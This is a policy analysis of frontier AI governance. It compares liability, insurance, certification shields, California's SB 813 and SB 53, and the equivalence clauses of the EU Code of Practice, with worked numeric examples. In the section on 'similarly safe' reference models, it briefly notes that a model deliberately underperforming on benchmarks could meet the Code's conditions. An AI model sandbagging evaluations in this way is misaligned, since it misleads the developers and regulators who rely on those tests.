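*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a journal in 1984) argues that whether liability works better than regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Private parties' knowledge of the risk and administrative costs usually favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay and their chances of escaping lawsuits favour regulation.

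### The determinants applied to a frontier developer

A developer knows its models and the cost of each precaution better than a regulator does. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the state only needs to measure the harm. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless, so a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, which requires much the same knowledge a regulator would need.

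Developers probably have less of an advantage over regulators in understanding risks in AI than in most industries. The policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A regulator that hears from every developer may also know of weaknesses that one company hasn't yet found in its own systems. Anthropic, for example, found its three breaches only after OpenAI had announced its own.

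Many of those who cause harm are never sued. If a criminal uses a model to trick thousands of people out of $200 each, few of them will know that a model was involved, and hardly any will hire a lawyer over $200. In California, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but the victim still has to find the developer and prove that it caused the harm.

Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore considers lawsuits more effective for very unlikely events. But each lawsuit is expensive. Ball reports that only about half of the money paid out in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Safety rules would also be cheap to administer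 because there are so few frontier developers. A yearly $1 million audit of each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $6 million a year, which is very little compared with the harms in question.

### When the developer can't pay

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is a twentieth of the expected harm.

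The table shows what three precautions would be worth to society and to this developer.

| Precaution | Reduction in expected harm | Developer's saving under strict liability | Developer's saving under negligence, if courts require the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger entirely | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
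| Limits the harm to $100 billion | $9 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

Under strict liability, limiting the harm to $100 billion saves the developer nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. A negligence rule works better here because a developer that has taken the required care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. But under either rule, a developer that cared only about money would refuse any of the three precautions if it cost $1 billion. It would also release the model for an expected profit of $2 billion, although the expected harm is five times as much.

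A richer company has more to lose, but its market value depends on future sales, and a catastrophe could destroy much of that value before a court could collect it. Managers may also be careful because they fear prison or care about the victims, but those motives don't come from the company's liability.

This problem does not arise for smaller harms. A developer worth $50 billion can pay for a $10 million accident, and could even pay for $1 billion in property damage, the threshold at which the American state laws classify an incident as catastrophic. Shavell concludes that it makes sense to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By the same reasoning, courts would handle most everyday AI harms, provided that victims can sue, and safety rules would cover disasters that no developer could pay for.

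### Using rules and liability together

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that using both liability and safety rules is generally better than using either alone. In its model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so a single rule is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Liability is also imperfect, because some companies that cause harm can't pay for it and others are never sued. When the two are combined, the rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

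Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine liability with safety rules: companies don't know in advance how much care a court will demand. This reason applies even if every injurer can pay and every victim sues.

The mathematics is in an earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987). A company chooses its level of precaution x to minimise

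C(x) + A(x)R(x),

where C is the cost of the precaution, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that a court will later find the precaution inadequate. Spending more reduces A, and it also reduces R.

Here is a simplified example, in millions of dollars. In the fourth column, the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that courts will demand $20 million of precautions, a 30% chance of $10 million, and a 30% chance of $30 million. In the last column, it thinks courts are equally likely to demand nothing or $40 million. The average demand is $20 million in both cases.

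| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, mild uncertainty | Developer's expected cost, great uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 56 | 66 | 49.2 | **38** |
| 20 | 40 | **60** | 32 | 40 |
| 30 | 35 | 65 | **30** | 47.5 |
| 40 | 33 | 73 | 40 | 40 |

It would be best for society if the developer spent $20 million. If the developer is slightly unsure how strict a court will be, it spends $30 million, because the extra $10 million ensures that no court will find it careless. If it is very unsure, it spends only $10 million, because a moderate increase wouldn't satisfy a strict court and isn't needed to satisfy a lenient one.

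In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, a legal minimum makes a company spend more on safety. This helps if the company would otherwise be too careless, but it makes an overcautious company even more cautious. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was a new technology at the time. Frontier AI seems similar, because courts have hardly begun to decide what a careful developer does.

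They also find that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of precaution. If a company knows that courts won't accept less than the minimum, it raises its estimate of what they will demand and spends more than the minimum to be safe. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, describe the original result as a conjecture and complete the argument by adding an assumption they consider mild.

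This finding does not justify weak rules against AI catastrophes. The model leaves out bankruptcy, and Kolstad and colleagues say that the minimum should equal the ideal level when there is no chance of a successful lawsuit. If a developer could pay for only a twentieth of the damage from a disaster, liability will do little to push it beyond the minimum. Even if rules and liability work better together, they may not be complements in the sense defined earlier. They could be substitutes that each still add something.

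### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks the flaws in liability can be fixed. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers should bear the cost of the risks they impose on people who never agreed to them. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most about them. It also covers dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it costs a developer little if its models turn out to be safe.

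Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one that leaves no courts operating. He would therefore make developers pay before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, even if the developer wasn't malicious or reckless. He calls these accidents near misses, but unlike the near misses defined earlier, they cause some harm, because somebody has to be injured to sue. He would also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous AI development and require developers to carry insurance.

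In the $50 billion example, ordinary liability leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the model also has a 50% chance of causing a $100 million accident that reveals the same danger. A punitive award of $19 billion for that accident would have an expected cost of $9.5 billion, equal to the unpaid harm. The developer can afford that award, so it has a reason to pay for precautions it would otherwise refuse.

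If the chance of the smaller accident were only 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that either. Like incident reporting, Weil's proposal therefore depends on warnings being reasonably common. He acknowledges that it works poorly when a smaller, similar accident is unlikely to happen before the catastrophe.

The award also depends on the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert tells the jury that the chance was 0.1% and another says 10%, the expected harm is either $1 billion or $100 billion, and nobody can tell from the accident which expert is right. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be lawful, and a $19 billion award would be 190 times the $100 million in compensation.

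Claimants may fail before they reach that stage, because the evidence of what went wrong is usually on the developer's computers. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have addressed this by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Europeans will still have a remedy under a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, but they won't have the specific help that the proposal offered people suing over negligent AI development.

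Very large awards could also discourage developers from reporting their own accidents. Under the self-reporting formula given earlier, a developer facing a $19 billion award and a $100 million fine for concealment would report an accident only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. This matters less when the victim already knows who caused the accident. When the victim doesn't know, Weil's damages could keep the state from getting the warnings that a reporting duty is meant to provide.

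### Insurance as a regulator

Insurance could turn a distant threat of lawsuits into a yearly bill. Suppose an insurer covers the same developer for $50 billion. If it has a 1% chance of paying out in a given year, it needs to charge at least $500 million. If its inspectors find that better monitoring would halve the risk, it can offer to cut the premium by $250 million. The developer then has a reason to install the monitoring now, and the insurer has a reason to check that it works, because the insurer would have to pay the claim.

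The insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. With $50 billion of cover, it would pay the same for a loss of $1 trillion as for one of $100 billion, so it has no more reason than the developer to prevent the larger loss. The developer won't voluntarily buy more cover, because full cover would cost $10 billion and protect it from an expected loss of only $0.5 billion. A law could require more. Compulsory cover of $200 billion, for example, would raise the premium to at least $2 billion and make the developer pay in advance for a fifth of the risk.

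Insurers would have to be willing to cover liability for AI accidents. They normally survive large claims by spreading them over many customers whose accidents are unrelated. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer may go years without a claim and then receive 1,000 at once. Selling more policies to users of that model doesn't spread the risk of such a common-cause failure.

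Insurers also need loss data to set a price. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, the industry would average about one disaster every ten years, so an insurer couldn't tell from claims alone whether each developer's risk was 1% or 0.5%. It would have to rely on tests, incident reports and audits. So insurance might make better use of these mechanisms, but it would have trouble replacing them.

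If the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is, compulsory insurance can weaken the developer's incentive to take care, because the developer pays the same premium whatever it does and the insurer pays for the damage. The insurer therefore needs access to the developer's records and models, and it faces the same difficulties as private auditors over trade secrets and incomplete evidence.

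Finally, companies buy liability insurance only if they might be held liable, and insurers can price it only if the law is predictable enough. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers struggled to find affordable cover, or any at all. If courts awarded damages as unpredictable as some of those Weil proposes might be, insurers could leave the AI market while the state was relying on them to inspect it.

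### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes giving up some liability in exchange for more oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and annually audit the developers that choose to join. No one could sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

He compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which fraud victims can't sue merely for supplying the fraudster. Intelligence has so many uses, he argues, that a developer could foresee almost any misuse, and holding it responsible for all of them would make it pay for much of what goes wrong in society. He also expects claimants to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would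 be the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm.

The comparison with other industries supports only part of Ball's proposal. As he says, many of the industries with liability protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history supports limiting liability in exchange for strong rules, so the value of his proposal depends on how strict the private bodies are.

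The protection wouldn't apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July attack, which came from OpenAI's own testing. Ball also suggests optional weaker versions. For example, the full protection might apply only to harm below $500 million. Above that, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

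Ball would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body by letting the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that body had certified. But the commission might hesitate to penalise companies that had done nothing wrong, especially if one body had certified most of the industry.

If the audits are good, certification and liability might be equivalent for deterring careless development, but not for compensating victims. Suppose certification has replaced liability for carelessness, and a criminal uses a certified model to attack a hospital, causing $300 million in damage. The hospital can sue the criminal, who probably can't pay, but it can't sue a developer that was merely careless. Under the present system it could sue the developer, though it might lose.

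A voluntary exchange would also give the companies that most need rules the least reason to join. A rich developer gains a lot from protection against liability, but a small one that would go bankrupt after any serious accident gains little, and liability wasn't deterring it much anyway.

### California's version

California nearly adopted such an exchange. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the January version of the bill, names Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, as the bill's source. The law firm Pillsbury described the original proposal as a "certification shield" that would give certified developers a defence against certain claims. In the early version preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the shield was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care that applied if an approved private body had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury.

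The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 dropped the presumption that an audited developer was careful. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit carried out to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a developer can still use it as evidence of care. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

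It isn't clear how much developers lost. Someone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of the presumption would have depended on how much evidence courts demanded to overcome it. An outright ban on lawsuits, as in Ball's main proposal, would have given developers much stronger protection.

The remaining provisions set up a system for approving auditors. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when they should lose that status. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act says explicitly that no developer has to hire one.

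Without the liability shield, a developer has less reason to volunteer for an audit, though customers or insurers might still ask for one. The advantage is that passing an audit can't excuse what the developer does afterwards. If a developer passes an audit in March and switches off its monitoring in April, a court can consider both facts.

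## How laws decide that one safeguard may stand in for another

Lawmakers can allow for better safeguards by writing an equivalence clause, which accepts another rule or measure in place of the one the law prescribes. A clause may base equivalence on the text of the two rules, their objectives or their results. It must also specify who makes the comparison, who must prove equivalence, and what happens if the substitute stops being good enough. The table compares four clauses from AI rules with two older ones from workplace safety and aviation.

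| Clause | What is compared | Who decides | Who has to prove it | When equivalence ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: a federal reporting rule in place of the state's | What the two rules require | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody in particular | The office must revoke its approval, and the state's duty applies again |
| EU Code: a different security measure | The objective of the listed measure | The developer first; the AI Office can review | The developer | The developer updates its report if its case for safety weakens materially |
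| EU Code: a "similarly safe or safer" model | The risks of two models | The developer first; the AI Office can review | The developer | Six months to find another model for comparison or do the skipped work |
| EU AI Act: "alternative adequate means" | The developer's measures and the Act's duties | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The developer | No set procedure; the Commission can demand changes or impose fines |
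| US workplace safety: a state programme in place of the federal one | How effective the standards and their enforcement are | The federal Labor Department | The state | Federal enforcement returns, after notice and a hearing |
| US aviation: a design that breaks a rule but compensates for it | Level of safety | The FAA, before it certifies the design | The manufacturer | The FAA can order changes to aircraft already in use |

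### California's clause

SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of California's rules for reporting critical safety incidents. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it will use this option, it satisfies California's reporting section to the extent that it follows the federal document.

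The office doesn't appear to have designated anything yet. It would have few options while Congress is still considering a frontier AI law.

"Stricter" and "equivalent" are easy to apply if two rules differ in only one respect. They would be harder to apply if, for example, a federal rule gave developers 20 days instead of 15 to report some incidents but also covered near misses. If the office required a match in every respect, only a near copy of SB 53 could qualify. If it judged the rule as a whole, it would have to decide how many extra near-miss reports make up for a five-day delay, and the statute gives no guidance on that.

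The clause is stronger on enforcement. A developer that chooses a designated federal rule and then breaks it violates California law, so California could still act if the federal agency didn't. This applies even to federal guidance, which normally isn't legally binding. An employee who revealed the breach would probably keep the whistleblower protection described earlier, because they would still be reporting a violation of state law.

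The office must revoke a designation once the federal document no longer meets the conditions. But the conditions concern the document's requirements and purpose. If a federal agency kept its rule but dismissed the staff who read the reports, the document would still meet the conditions, and California would not have to revoke the designation.

### When a different body receives the report

Under an explicit provision of SB 53, the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. Whether the two duties are equivalent depends on the function, the first parameter of the earlier definition. If the function is to ensure that some government learns of the incident, a report to the federal government fulfills it. A federal report might even work better, since a federal agency could warn developers in every state and compare the report with classified intelligence.

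But state agencies might need the report to respond to an emergency in California, and the state's yearly public summary covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If most large developers switched to a federal rule and nobody forwarded their reports, the summary would omit their incidents, and readers might think AI had become safer.

Enforcement would also be weaker, because California could fine a developer for failing to send a federal report but might never find out that it wasn't sent. In the earlier model of self-reporting, the fine would stay the same, but the state's chance of discovering a concealed incident would fall.

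The office could avoid most of this if, before designating the rule, it arranged for the federal agency to send it copies. The statute doesn't require such an arrangement, but it lets the office choose whether to designate any rule at all.

### Alternative measures in the EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the official text of the EU Code's safety chapter, pairs each listed security measure with an objective. For example, a company should have a policy on removable media, such as USB sticks, to reduce the risk of malware infection. Measure 6.2 lets the company meet the same objective another way, perhaps by buying computers without USB ports. The company must justify the change in its model report to the AI Office. This is close to UNCITRAL's method for paper documents, because the Code's drafters wrote down what each requirement was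 for.

Only some of the objectives set a standard, though. "Prevention of unauthorised copying" is demanding, but almost any measure achieves some "reduction of the risk of social engineering". The standard comes mainly from a separate requirement that the measures meet a security goal. That goal must include protection against insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

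A company could test an alternative safeguard by hiring such a team to attack it. Ten failed attacks could cost €10 million and would show with 95% confidence only that attacks succeed less than about 26% of the time. That is still much better evidence than a written argument that the alternative should work.

The Code lets a developer use the alternative before justifying it, but the AI Office must receive the justification by the time the model goes on the market. If the office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report needn't cover security measures. A released model could therefore rely on a weak alternative for three weeks before the regulator reads the justification for it.

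Measure 8.1, on who in the company is responsible for risk, is much vaguer. The Code presumes that a company has met this measure if it follows a list of arrangements. One is that whoever assures the board about the company's risk management has the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent", but the Code doesn't define "equivalent" here.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs clarification more than the other measures on responsibility, and interprets it partly by its purpose. Internal audit in this measure is meant to tell the board whether the company's risk management is adequate. On that reading, an outside firm that answers to the board could be equivalent to internal audit, but a team that does exactly the same work could not be if it answers to the executives it checks.

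The Code states this principle most broadly in recital (f), where signatories recognise that if developers can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes by other, more efficient means, those means advance the state of the art and deserve consideration for wider adoption. A recital explains what the drafters wanted and doesn't release anyone from a measure. But many measures require only "appropriate" action, which the Code defines to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, so developers still have considerable freedom.

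Outcomes are the right thing to compare in principle, but catastrophes are too rare for a developer's record to show how likely it is to cause one. A developer with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer with a 1% chance each year still has a 90% chance. Their records will probably look identical, so a developer that claims an equal outcome will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as attack tests or deliberately planted faults.

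### Relying on another model's assessment

Under the Code, a developer can also skip some work on a model if it has already assessed a similar one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has much less to do for the other two, as long as it protects them in similar ways.

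Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

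A model that qualifies doesn't need an external evaluation for that risk. The developer also doesn't have to give external evaluators access to the model after release.

This makes sense for a small model from the same family, because a second evaluation would mostly repeat the first. But the first and third conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so a developer that looks less carefully for differences can meet them more easily. A model that deliberately underperforms on the benchmarks could meet the second. To address this, the Code requires a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement errors, and the developer has to justify its conclusion to the AI Office.

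The reference model may not have gone through the Code's full assessment either. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Small differences could also add up over a chain of comparisons, because the Code doesn't clearly rule out using each similarly safe model as the reference for the next. If each model scored 2% higher than the last, the model after ten steps would score about 22% higher than the first, even though no single increase looked important. Developers and the AI Office could prevent this by comparing every model with the original reference.

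If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. If an incident revealed that Opus has a dangerous capability its evaluators missed, the smaller models might have it too, but the clause would still allow the developer six months to complete the missing evaluations. Some models are close to replacement by then. Other parts of the Code should make the developer act sooner, because it must update its report on a model within a reasonable time if a serious incident involving a similar model undermines the case for safety.

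### When no external evaluator is available

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a developer may go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone adequately qualified. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An internal test doesn't count as a replacement for the external evaluation.

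Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of a certain disaster, and its staff estimate the chance at 0.6% from their own tests. It might reasonably go ahead if outside reviewers confirm that estimate. Without that confirmation, the developer might consider that its staff could have underestimated the risk by half, making the true figure 1.2%, so it would need more safeguards before release.

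This is more honest than calling the internal test equivalent, because the gap stays visible and the developer has to make an allowance for it. But the Code leaves the size of that allowance to the developer, which wants to release the model. A developer could also make the search for an evaluator fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would have to explain to the AI Office why it had no evaluator, so the office might notice.

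The office may be lenient at first. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) planned to consider, when enforcing the rules, that external evaluation was still a young field with inconsistent methods.

### "Alternative adequate means" under the AI Act

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds safety duties for the most powerful ones. The Commission's guidelines describe three ways to show compliance, which differ mainly in how much the developer has to prove:

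- *Harmonised standards.* Once official European standards exist, a developer that follows them gets a legal presumption that it complies.
- *An approved code of practice.* A developer that follows the Code gets no presumption, but the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine.
- *Alternative adequate means.* The developer reports its own measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

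Even a developer that rejects the Code is therefore likely to be measured against it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the alternative route "much less straightforward". Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the extra burden of the alternative route may keep some of them in it.

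xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, says xAI must therefore show by alternative adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Since xAI did sign the safety chapter, its case can't show what would count as equivalent for safety. Meta would be a better test of that, because it isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. For any model that Article 55 covers, Meta would also have to show that its safety measures are adequate.

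The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent one set of requests for information that month about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

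The Commission doesn't seem to have published a decision on whether any developer's alternative means are adequate. Until it does, developers have no precedent to follow, and outsiders can't tell how strict the test is.

### Two older tests

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an American state can run its own workplace-safety programme in place of the federal one. The state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones in providing safe workplaces, and the state must show that it has the necessary legal powers, staff and money. The Labor Department then assesses the programme in operation for at least three years before it gives up its own enforcement powers there.

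The test works well when the two rules contain numbers that can be compared. Federal rules generally required home builders to protect workers from falls of six feet or more, while Arizona set the height at 15 feet. The Labor Department rejected Arizona's rule in 2015, and the state went back to the federal rule.

Enforcement is harder to compare. In 1991 a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, some of whom couldn't escape because the exits were locked. North Carolina ran its own programme, whose rules banned locked exits, but its inspectors had never visited the plant in its 11 years of operation. Anyone comparing only the text of the state and federal rules would have found nothing wrong. California's clause for federal AI rules calls for comparing only requirements, so the same kind of failure could go unnoticed.

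The text of the 1970 Act avoids that mistake by including enforcement in the comparison. But in 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the department still hadn't determined whether the state programmes were at least as effective as its own, partly because it hadn't defined effectiveness. Officials struggled with this comparison even after four decades and with thousands of injuries a year to count, so AI regulators will probably find it harder.

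The FAA judges equivalence one design at a time. It can certify an aircraft that doesn't comply with a particular safety rule if other features compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer proposes those features and supplies the evidence, and the FAA decides whether they are equivalent before it certifies the design.

The FAA accepted a substitute safeguard when it certified the Cirrus SR20, a small aircraft, in 1998. The rules required manufacturers to show that a pilot could recover from a spin. Cirrus instead offered a wing that made spins less likely and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Many spins begin too close to the ground for any recovery, so preventing them could save people whom the original rule wouldn't have helped. The substitute also added a condition, because the parachute works only if the pilot remembers to use it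 and the aircraft is high enough.

The FAA could study decades of spin accidents, and engineers could test the wing and parachute repeatedly. An AI regulator lacks these advantages, but the FAA's procedure would still be useful for AI because the agency reviews the evidence before the public is exposed to the risk, whereas the EU Code lets a developer decide first.

### Flexible aims and detailed rules

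The argument for flexible rules is strong in AI because the technology changes faster than the law. The AI Office is due to review the Code at least every two years, but a security method could become obsolete well before the next review. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called many of the safety commitments in a draft of the Code "overly prescriptive" and warned that they would lock in practices that were still evolving. If a law prescribes one method, a developer that invents a better one may have to pay for both or abandon its own.

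Detailed rules can also produce compliance only on paper. A company can have a thorough written policy on USB sticks that nobody follows. An objective of keeping malware out at least gives the inspector a reason to ask whether any is getting in.

Defenders of specific requirements would reply that an official can check whether a developer met a deadline far more easily than judge whether a new monitoring system protects people as well as an external evaluation would. The developer knows its own system far better than the official does, and it has the most reason to propose a substitute when the substitute is cheaper. An official who can't tell whether the substitute is as good may approve it because the developer's argument is well written.

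The submission in the lobbying register also objected to draft measures that would have made developers prove their own compliance, because this would reverse the burden of proof. That objection is weak when a developer asks to replace a listed measure, because the developer has chosen to depart from it and holds most of the evidence. If the regulator had to prove that the substitute was worse, the developer would gain from keeping poor records.

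Even a competent official will make mistakes. Suppose developers propose 100 substitutes, of which 80 are at least as good as the measures they would replace. An official approves 95% of the good ones and 30% of the 20 weaker ones. That makes 82 approvals, six of them wrong, or about one in 14. If the errors are independent, a developer with ten approved substitutes would have about a 53% chance that at least one was weaker than the original. But a law without an equivalence clause would have ruled out all 80 good substitutes, some of which might have been better than the listed measures.

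Better officials would improve both figures. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They worried that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Without such people, a regulator can enforce a deadline but can't competently judge whether a new method is as safe as an old one.

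The best clause for AI therefore probably combines a specific default and a stated objective, as in the EU Code's security measures, with the FAA's practice of deciding on a substitute before it is used. A developer could follow the default without asking anyone, but would have to convince the regulator before relying on a substitute. The delay would burden developers, and a regulator might reasonably allow exceptions for urgent security repairs.

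### A proposal for federal law

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let a developer satisfy a state requirement by complying with a federal duty. The federal duty would have to cover the same conduct and be at least as protective. Other state laws would stay in force, states could still set stricter rules, and compliance wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits.

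This is narrower than a general ban on state AI laws, and stricter than California's "substantially equivalent" standard. ARI doesn't say who would decide whether a federal duty was protective enough. If the law didn't say either, developers sued by a state would probably argue in their defence that the federal duty was protective enough, and courts might disagree with one another. A developer could also argue that reporting an incident to a federal agency is the same conduct as reporting it to California, and California could answer that a report it never sees protects it less than one it receives.

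ARI also says which checks can't replace each other. Under its plan, examiners would assess both whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually do much of the first assessment, but the government would always do the second, because it involves deciding how safe is safe enough. ARI would also require both model tests and company inspections, since each can reveal failures the other misses.

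Private verifiers would take over gradually. In the first phase, the government would carry out every examination. In the second, the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for every type of risk. In the third, two private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, would carry out most of the examinations, and the government would still carry out some.

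None of the AI clauses above requires the evidence that the second phase would provide. In that phase, two examiners would look at the same developer at the same time, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. However, the regulator would move to the next phase once it had certified that there were enough accredited verifiers. The regulator should also have to show that the verifiers had found what the government's examiners found, since many verifiers could all miss the same problems.

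The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The state duties it had satisfied would then apply again, but a state that had relied on federal examiners might have nobody left to enforce them.
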